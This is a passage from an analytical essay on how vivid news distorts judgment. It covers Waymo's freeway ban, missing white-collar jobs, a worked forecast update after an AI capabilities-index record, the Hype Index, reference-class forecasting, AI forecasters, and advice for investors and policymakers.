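The department also had evidence beyond that week's incidents. Waymo had paused freeway rides in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones, and the cars kept entering them, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The ban did not affect rides on city streets, where the evidence for Waymo's safety is strongest. The video may have made officials act sooner, but the decision fits the evidence reasonably well.

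The ban could still do harm if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often. Nobody can estimate that harm properly without a comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers on freeways. Waymo and the state should publish one before arguing over the 82% figure.

### Jobs that companies never created

Some changes never produce an incident for journalists to report. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. As Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), they attribute the gap to companies not hiring people, rather than to layoffs, and suggest AI as a possible cause.

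If AI caused only a tenth of the gap, it would account for 150,000 missing jobs, a far greater direct harm than the Australian breach or the freeway incidents. Yet the gap seems to have drawn little policy of its own, and American governments have mostly tried to collect information. Since 2025 New York State has asked companies that give notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed that large companies report the layoffs they made and the vacancies they left unfilled because of AI. Neither measure would count jobs that companies decided not to create.

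Lack of attention could explain the weak response, but so could uncertainty about why white-collar employment fell below its old trend. Companies hired unusually fast after the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, so this might have happened even without AI. A government that doesn't know the cause can't easily choose a remedy. For instance, retraining people for other office jobs would make little sense if AI were about to take over those jobs too.

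### Do vivid dangers crowd out ordinary ones?

Critics of AI safety campaigns often argue that dramatic scenarios like human extinction distract governments from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fraud. Legislators have limited time, and the response to Love Canal shows how a government can spend billions of dollars on one danger and little on more common ones.

The best direct evidence is less worrying. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading headlines about AI catastrophes made people more concerned about catastrophes, but no less concerned about immediate harms. This does not rule out crowding out in a legislature, because it is easier for a person to worry about both issues at once than for a committee to hold hearings on both at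 once.

Others think that governments should pay more attention to striking incidents, because averages can hide how a system will fail. Kuran and Sunstein unintentionally provide an example in their discussion of TWA Flight 800, which exploded in 1996 and killed 230 people. The government responded with new airport security measures, whose total cost they estimated at more than $6 billion. They considered this an overreaction, because nothing pointed to terrorism and airport delays could push travellers to drive, which is more dangerous. They were right about the crash, which investigators later blamed on a fuel tank explosion. But in 2001 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, which showed that a good safety record can be a poor guide to what a determined attacker might do. The attacks don't show that the money was well spent, because the new measures had not stopped the hijackers.

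Past frequencies are even less reliable for AI agents, because the agents keep changing. If time horizons kept growing at their recent pace, they would more than triple between the Australian breach in June 2026 and January 2027, the earliest that Australia's planned AI laws could take effect. A government that waited for several years of accident statistics would be regulating systems that few people still used. Rapid change is also a reason not to write detailed rules around one incident, since the next generation of agents may fail differently.

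### How much harm, and how much of a warning?

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing the harm an incident causes with its value as a warning. The harm is the injury, loss or damage that results, while the warning value depends on how much the incident should change people's estimates of future harm.

Suppose officials think there is a 1% chance that AI agents will break into important government systems next year and cause $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million. An agent then breaks into a minor website and does $1 million of damage, and the officials reasonably raise the chance to 5%. The expected loss rises to $500 million, an increase of 400 times the damage from the breach. If a second agent gets in by the same method a week later, the officials may learn almost nothing from it, even if it does just as much damage. The second breach could still receive more coverage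 than the first, particularly if it involves a famous person's records.

The freeway incidents are a good example of a warning without an injury. If each Waymo had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of missing a road closure, three cars would all miss the same closure only once in a billion times. A flaw in their shared software or its map is a much more likely explanation. That flaw could affect every car in the fleet, whereas one careless human driver doesn't make others careless.

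Even a long record of safe driving can miss a rare fault. Imagine one that causes a crash with five deaths every 300 million miles, on average. It would kill about 1.7 people per 100 million miles, more than the American average of roughly 1.2 for all driving. The chance that such a crash would not happen in 271.3 million miles is

e^(−271.3 / 300) = 40%

There is no evidence that Waymo's cars have a fault like this, and they have probably prevented hundreds of injuries. But the 82% reduction in injury crashes can't rule out such a fault. By contrast, the harm from the missing jobs may be large, but each month's employment figures add so little to what economists already know that no single report seems to call for action.

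Officials usually have to respond to a warning before they know whether it was a fluke, so it matters how easily they can reverse their decision. California's ban will end when Waymo provides sufficient evidence that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. If the incidents prove misleading, riders will have lost some months of freeway rides. Congress set no comparable condition for ending Superfund, and kept adding money long after scientists had rejected the study that put Love Canal back on the front page.

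## How to correct a forecast for salience

A forecaster can protect herself from a vivid headline by writing down what she expects before the news arrives. She can then correct for salience in five steps:

1. Record the forecast before the news, with a range and the reasons for it.
2. When the news comes, subtract the expected result from the actual one. Only the difference is a surprise.
3. Remove anything that was already public.
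4. Estimate how much likelier the remaining surprise would be under a rival hypothesis than under the current one.
5. Multiply the odds by that number, and stop there.

People tend to skip the first step because they think they will remember what they expected. After President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to recall the probabilities they had given to various outcomes before the trips. For events they believed had happened, most people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. Someone who misremembers this way will rarely feel surprised, and will revise too little.

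### Claude Fable 5.2's record

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equals a little over four months of progress at that rate.

But about two of those months had already passed. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis' page on the model. That was 67 days before Fable 5.2. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, the record should have risen by 14 × 67 / 365 = 2.6 points in that time.

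| | Points |
|---|---|
| Previous record | 169 |
| Growth expected in 67 days | 2.6 |
| Expected new record | 171.6 |
| Actual new record | 174 |
| Surprise | 2.4 |

A forecaster can judge whether 2.4 points is a lot by doing the same subtraction for earlier records. Epoch AI lists the 13 record-setting models behind its trend, which gives 12 steps from one record to the next. The surprises ranged from about −2 to +2.3 points, with a typical size of about 1.5. Fable 5.2's surprise was about as large as the largest of these, from OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. After each of the two largest upward surprises, o1 and o3, the next record rose by less than expected. Some of Fable 5.2's 2.4 points may also be noise that will disappear in the same way.

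The scale can also shift. In September, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. By 23 October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had Fable 5.1 at 166, and by November GPT-6 Astra was at 169. The most likely reason is that Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new benchmark results can change old scores. A forecaster who compared 174 with the 166 in her notes would have found a surprise of 5.4 points, more than half of it due to the revision of an old model's score.

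Checking for stale news makes a similar difference. Using data from 1 September, Epoch AI projected a record of about 167.9 for 9 November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was six points above that projection, at the top of the range. GPT-6 Astra's 169 was already 3.7 points above the trend on the day it came out. A forecaster who had adjusted for those 3.7 points then should not count them again because a newer model is also above the trend.

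The next step is to compare two hypotheses. One is that the record is still rising by 14 points a year. The other is that the pace has doubled to 28 since the start of September, which would make the expected rise 5.1 points instead of 2.6. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October makes this a reasonable rival to consider, although METR was not measuring the index. If surprises follow a bell curve, the relative chance of a rise of five points under each hypothesis is

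e^(−½ × ((5 − expected rise) / spread)²)

Past surprises suggest a spread of 1.5 points, but 2 is safer because the published scores are whole numbers and the newest models' scores are uncertain. With a spread of 2, the formula gives about 0.48 for the old pace and 1.00 for the doubled pace, so the record was about twice as likely if the pace had doubled.

The forecaster also needs a starting probability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes one earlier acceleration in about four years of data, a 90% increase in pace in April 2024. That suggests a roughly 20% chance of a near-doubling in any given year, although one case is weak evidence for a base rate. News that is twice as likely under the faster pace raises the probability from 20% to 33%, and her forecast for the index's growth over the next year from 16.8 points to 18.7. Someone who extended the latest jump at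 the same speed would forecast 27 points.

The answer depends a lot on the spread. The probability of a faster pace rises to 48% with a spread of 1.5 points, but only to 26% with a spread of 3. A forecaster who has read METR's report may want to start above 20%, but she can't then use the report again as a reason to revise.

By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. The tie was new information even though it wasn't another five-point jump, because a second company reaching the same level makes a fluke less likely. Even the first record would not have surprised the Manifold traders who had forecast a score in that range in March.

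A forecast about jobs should change less than a forecast about the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee.

### Estimating a personal correction

The steps above require a judgment about the strength of the evidence, and people misjudge it in different ways. A forecaster can estimate her own tendency from a log of past forecasts. This invented log covers six predictions of benchmark scores, in per cent:

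| News | Coverage | Old forecast | New forecast | Result | Her change | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big model launch | Heavy | 40 | 60 | 50 | +20 | +10 |
| Viral demonstration | Heavy | 30 | 40 | 38 | +10 | +8 |
| Disappointing launch | Heavy | 70 | 60 | 68 | −10 | −2 |
| Technical paper | Light | 20 | 24 | 28 | +4 | +8 |
| Minor update | Light | 50 | 52 | 51 | +2 | +1 |
| Flaw in a method | Light | 60 | 56 | 55 | −4 | −5 |

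The factor by which she should have multiplied her changes is

correction = sum of (her change × change needed) / sum of (her change)²

For the heavily covered news, the ratio is 300 / 600 = 0.5, so she should halve her changes. For the lightly covered news, it is 54 / 36 = 1.5, so she should multiply them by 1.5. If she is inclined to raise a forecast from 30% to 50% after a famous launch, she should raise it to 40% instead. If she is inclined to raise it from 30% to 34% after an obscure paper, she should raise it to 36%.

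Three forecasts are far too few to trust. Without the technical paper, the second correction would drop from 1.5 to 1.1. A cautious forecaster can start from a correction of 1, which means no change, and let the evidence move her away from it gradually:

correction to use = (n × estimate + 10) / (n + 10)

Here n is the number of forecasts in the log. With an estimate of 0.5, she would use 0.88 if the log had three forecasts and 0.6 if it had 40. The 10 is a judgment about how sceptical to be, and someone who expects her habits to change should choose a larger number. She will also need a much longer log for yes-or-no questions, because one outcome is little evidence of whether 60% was a better forecast than 70%.

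A correction must be able to enlarge a forecaster's revisions as well as shrink them. Suppose her revisions are about right on average, but because her log is short, her estimated correction factor is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. If she accepts only factors below 1 because she assumes everyone overreacts to AI news, she will use 0.8 half the time and 1 the other half, and so revise by 10% too little on average. In the AI Digest survey, a blanket discount would have made most of the median forecasts worse.

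The log also has to include news that she decided to ignore. If she records only the developments that made her revise a forecast, she won't find the ones she was wrong to ignore.

### Choosing developments without using coverage

A forecaster can find neglected developments by drawing them at random from a list compiled for another purpose. Epoch AI's data include nearly 60 models released between January and mid-August 2026, but only four of them set a record on the index. Someone who follows only the record-setters misses most of what companies released, including cheaper models and ones that anyone can download.

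Each month, a forecaster could draw five models from such a list, write down a predicted score for each based on its maker and release date, and then look up the actual scores. If they are usually higher than she predicted, her picture of ordinary AI progress is out of date. She can do this even if no newspaper mentioned the models.

Random draws should supplement the headlines rather than replace them. A sample of ten from Epoch AI's list would have had about a 46% chance of missing all four record-setters, which matter more than most releases. The list is also biased toward well-known models, because a model needs enough benchmark results to receive a score and researchers are more likely to test models that people have heard of. It also leaves out robots, chips, laws and accidents. Someone forecasting AI's effect on the economy would do better to draw from company filings or job statistics.

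Forecasters can also schedule their updates independently of news coverage. Kokotajlo observed that people tend to rethink their AGI forecasts around dramatic events. A forecaster who reviews hers on the first Monday of every month will still take those events into account, but she will consider them alongside less publicized evidence, and often after the excitement has faded.

### The Hype Index

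For shares, Cao, Wunkaew and Geman (2025), in *The Hype Index*, offer a direct measure of which companies get more coverage than their size would suggest. They counted English-language headlines about 101 large American companies from December 2023 to April 2025. Their basic index is a company's share of the news. The adjusted version divides this by the company's share of market value:

adjusted Hype Index = (company's articles / all articles) / (company's market value / total market value)

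A company with 6% of the articles and 3% of the market value scores 2. The adjustment changes the results a great deal:

| Sector | Share of news | Adjusted index |
|---|---|---|
| Financials | 19.4% | 1.59 |
| Information technology | 19.3% | 0.52 |
| Industrials | 10.3% | 2.24 |
| Utilities | 1.8% | 1.89 |
| Real estate | 1.4% | 3.12 |

Technology companies received nearly a fifth of the coverage but had the lowest adjusted score of all 11 sectors. Cao and colleagues warn that this does not make them under-hyped in any absolute sense. They recommend comparing the index over time and between companies.

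The biggest problem with using the index to detect overpriced AI shares is that it divides by market value. Suppose a company has 5% of the news and 5% of the market value, and enthusiasm then doubles its share price while its coverage stays the same. It now has about 9.5% of the market value, so its score falls from 1 to 0.53, and it looks less hyped because its shares have become more expensive. The reverse happened to Intel, whose score rose sharply in August 2024, partly because its share price collapsed.

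News also need not be proportional to market value, since a company worth twice as much does not make twice as many announcements. The real estate score rests on only two companies. The index counts headlines rather than readers, doesn't distinguish favourable headlines from unfavourable ones, and can't cover private companies such as OpenAI.

Cao and colleagues cite Nvidia as evidence that such measures work. Its stock met an earlier paper's "overhyped" criterion in November 2024, at $149, and fell to under $87 the following April. But that is one case, and the fall came just after new American tariffs had hit the whole market. A sudden rise in the index could still be a useful prompt to check whether a company has released new information, as long as nobody treats it as a signal to sell.

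### Training, reference classes and averaging

The Good Judgment Project provides the best evidence that people can learn to forecast more accurately. Its researchers, led in part by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course of less than an hour that covered base rates, averaging and common biases. In a 2016 paper, Welton Chang and colleagues reported that the training improved Brier scores, where lower is better, by 6% to 11% in each of the tournament's four years. A 10% improvement would lower a score from 0.20 to 0.18.

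That gain is modest, but it took little effort. The course taught many things at once, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from resisting vivid news. A 2020 study of the same tournament by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues is more relevant to this question. They analysed more than 400,000 predictions and found that the most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts, while less skilled ones tended to keep their first answer or make rare, large changes. Training seems to have helped partly by making revisions smaller.

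Small revisions are not always best. Most of the questions concerned world politics, where little usually changes before the deadline. Someone who made only small revisions to her AI revenue forecasts in 2025 would have fallen far behind actual revenue.

Reference-class forecasting is a more formal way to use base rates. A forecaster collects similar past projects and looks at how they turned out, instead of imagining how the current one will go. Daniel Kahneman described a team he belonged to that was writing a school textbook. The members guessed they would need about two more years. He then asked one of them, an expert on curriculums, how long similar teams had taken. The expert realized that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

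The Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned this idea into a procedure for large construction projects. He and the consultancy COWI found that British planners would need to add 40% to the estimated cost of a rail project to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to have an 80% chance. For a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, these additions raised the base estimate of £255 million to £357 million and £400 million. Its promoters had planned for £320 million. The city eventually built a shortened combination of two lines for £776 million. The routes differ too much for an exact comparison, but even the corrected figures were probably too low.

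In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared forecasting methods using data from real projects and found that reference-class forecasts of cost and time were more accurate than those from the usual planning methods. The difficulty in AI is choosing the class. The 12 earlier records on the Epoch Capabilities Index are a natural class for Fable 5.2's score, but for AGI, someone could choose past inventions, past claims about AGI or past growth in computing power, and get a different answer from each. Forecasters should choose the class before they see what it implies, or report the results for several.

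J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, reviewed 30 comparisons in 2001 and found that a simple average of several forecasts had errors about 12.5% smaller than those of the typical forecast included. The reductions ranged from 3% to 24% and were largest when the forecasts came from different methods and data.

The average of well-informed people's forecasts tends to underreact, so the Good Judgment Project also pushed its averages away from 50%, a step called extremizing. One method raises the odds to a power. For example, an average forecast of 70% has odds of 2.33, and raising them to the power 1.5 gives 3.56, or 78%. Extremizing helped in the tournament, but it would do harm if every forecaster relied on the same story, because their average would already reflect everything they know.

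### AI forecasters

An AI system can read hundreds of articles, look up a base rate and apply the five steps without fatigue. The best evidence on how well such systems predict events comes from ForecastBench, which tests them on questions about future events. In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

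Some of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as economic statistics, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI systems caught up with superforecasters on the data-series questions in May 2026, and 17 entries now rank above them in preliminary results. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market and forecasting-site questions, which more often require judgment about unusual events.

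"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because the results fit a small lead for the humans as well as equal skill. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it were exactly as accurate as superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large 41% of the time. The p-values for xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A bigger weakness is that the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and the estimate becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

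AI looks weaker in Metaculus's tournaments than on ForecastBench. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, a team of Metaculus's best human forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests, and the margin was larger in the last two. In May 2026 its professional forecasters were still ahead of every individual bot, and a simple extrapolation of the trend had the bots catching up around June 2027. The results differ partly because people write Metaculus's questions, while many of ForecastBench's come from templates that suit a system able to look up a lot of data quickly. The team contests also took place before the newest models existed.

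Some earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters deserve more scepticism because researchers tested the models on events that had already happened. The outcomes may have appeared in the models' training data or search results. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid this problem by using questions about future events.

Forecasts can be accurate on average and still have attention bias. AI models learn from text, and people write far more about some companies than others. CFA Institute's *Attention Bias in AI-Driven Investing* (2026), an article by the finance researcher Toghrul Aghbabali, argues that models may therefore be too optimistic about large, popular companies and too cautious about obscure ones. It cites research in which models' investment recommendations depended systematically on company size and sector. In a study Aghbabali co-wrote, investors traded in the same direction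 more often after ChatGPT's release.

Neither finding proves that coverage is the cause. Large companies are also safer and more profitable than small ones on average, so a model's preference for them could be justified. Investors may have moved together because they were all reacting to the AI boom.

Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin (2023) used a GPT model to classify news headlines as good or bad for a company, and calculated how much someone would have earned by trading on its answers. They then removed the companies' names and repeated the test. For headlines from the period covered by the model's training data, trading on the anonymous versions would have earned more, especially for large companies. What the model had learned about a famous company apparently interfered with its assessment of the headline.

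A forecaster can remove the names from a piece of news before asking a model to assess it, then compare the answer with the one the model gives when the names are present. A forecaster can also show the model the same benchmark result as a line in a table and as a front-page story. This is much easier with a model than with people, because the model can judge each version without having seen the other. Asking several models instead does not remove the bias toward salient news if they learned from much the same text.

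### A version for investors

An investor can use the same steps, but her mistakes cost money immediately and she rarely has time to calculate odds. Two simple rules reduce much of the risk.

The first correction is to wait before buying a share that has just had a burst of attention. In the studies of Google searches and Robinhood, much of the reversal came within weeks, mainly among small companies. Suppose half of these price jumps come mostly from attention and lose 10% over the next month, while the other half reflect real news and gain another 4%. Waiting a month then avoids an average loss of 5% and gives up an average gain of 2%. The evidence of reversals is much weaker for very large companies, so the average loss avoided might be only 1%, which is less than the gain given up.

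Waiting before selling can help too. Someone who sold Nvidia at the close on the day of the DeepSeek panic got about $118 a share, but three and a half weeks later the price was about $140. Waiting fails when bad news keeps coming, as it did for Nvidia's shareholders in the autumn of 2026. A more dependable benefit of waiting is that it reduces trading. In a study of American households between 1991 and 1996, Barber and Odean found that those who traded most earned 11.4% a year while the market returned 17.9%.

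The second rule is to limit the size of each position in advance. An investor who keeps Nvidia to 3% of her portfolio loses about 1.4% of the portfolio when the shares fall by 46%. The limit protects her even if she can't tell hype from information, so it is more robust than trying to time the market.

Investors should limit their total AI holdings, including those held through funds, because AI shares tend to fall together. A limit on each company is not enough, since ten companies at 3% each make up 30% of a portfolio. Many people also own more AI shares than they realize. By Krugman's count, someone with all her money in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 already has nearly half of it in AI. If she moves a tenth of her money into an AI fund, her total rises to about 55%.

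Investors who use AI to find ideas should also check whether the model keeps recommending large or fashionable companies. CFA Institute's article suggests that this pattern may reflect bias rather than opportunity, and that investors should extend their searches to companies that few people cover.

### A version for policymakers

Officials can't wait a month after every alarming incident, because some incidents are early signs of worse ones. But they can decide beforehand which figures to look at, such as standing indicators, which an agency publishes on a fixed schedule whether or not anything dramatic has happened.

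A useful indicator for AI agents would be the number of security incidents per million tasks. Suppose that companies report 20 incidents one year and 40 the next, and the use of agents triples. The headlines will be about the doubling, but the rate per task has fallen by a third. The total still matters because it measures the harm done, but the rate is better evidence of whether agents are getting safer. Governments would have to require companies to report both incidents and usage. Otherwise, reported incidents could rise just because journalists had started looking for them.

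An agency could also announce in advance what it will do when an indicator passes a certain level. It might promise a public review if the rate doubles, or if the time horizon of the best model passes a set number of hours. This would make officials act on gradual changes that never make the front page, such as companies not hiring people. Indicators can't replace judgment about new dangers, because nobody builds an indicator for a problem nobody has thought of. Companies may also learn to keep a published number low without making their systems safer.

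Review dates address the opposite problem of rules that outlast the reason for them. If time horizons kept growing at their recent pace, they would increase about tenfold in a year, so a detailed rule about what agents may do could soon be badly out of date. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider each year whether to change the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses.

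A review date guarantees only that somebody will have to look at the rule again. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave investigators new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set 16 sections to expire at the end of 2005. It extended the deadline briefly and then, in March 2006, made 14 of them permanent. To make it harder to renew a law without scrutiny, legislators could state in the original law what they expect it to achieve and which figures would show that it had failed. They could also make the law lapse unless an independent body publishes those figures before the renewal vote.
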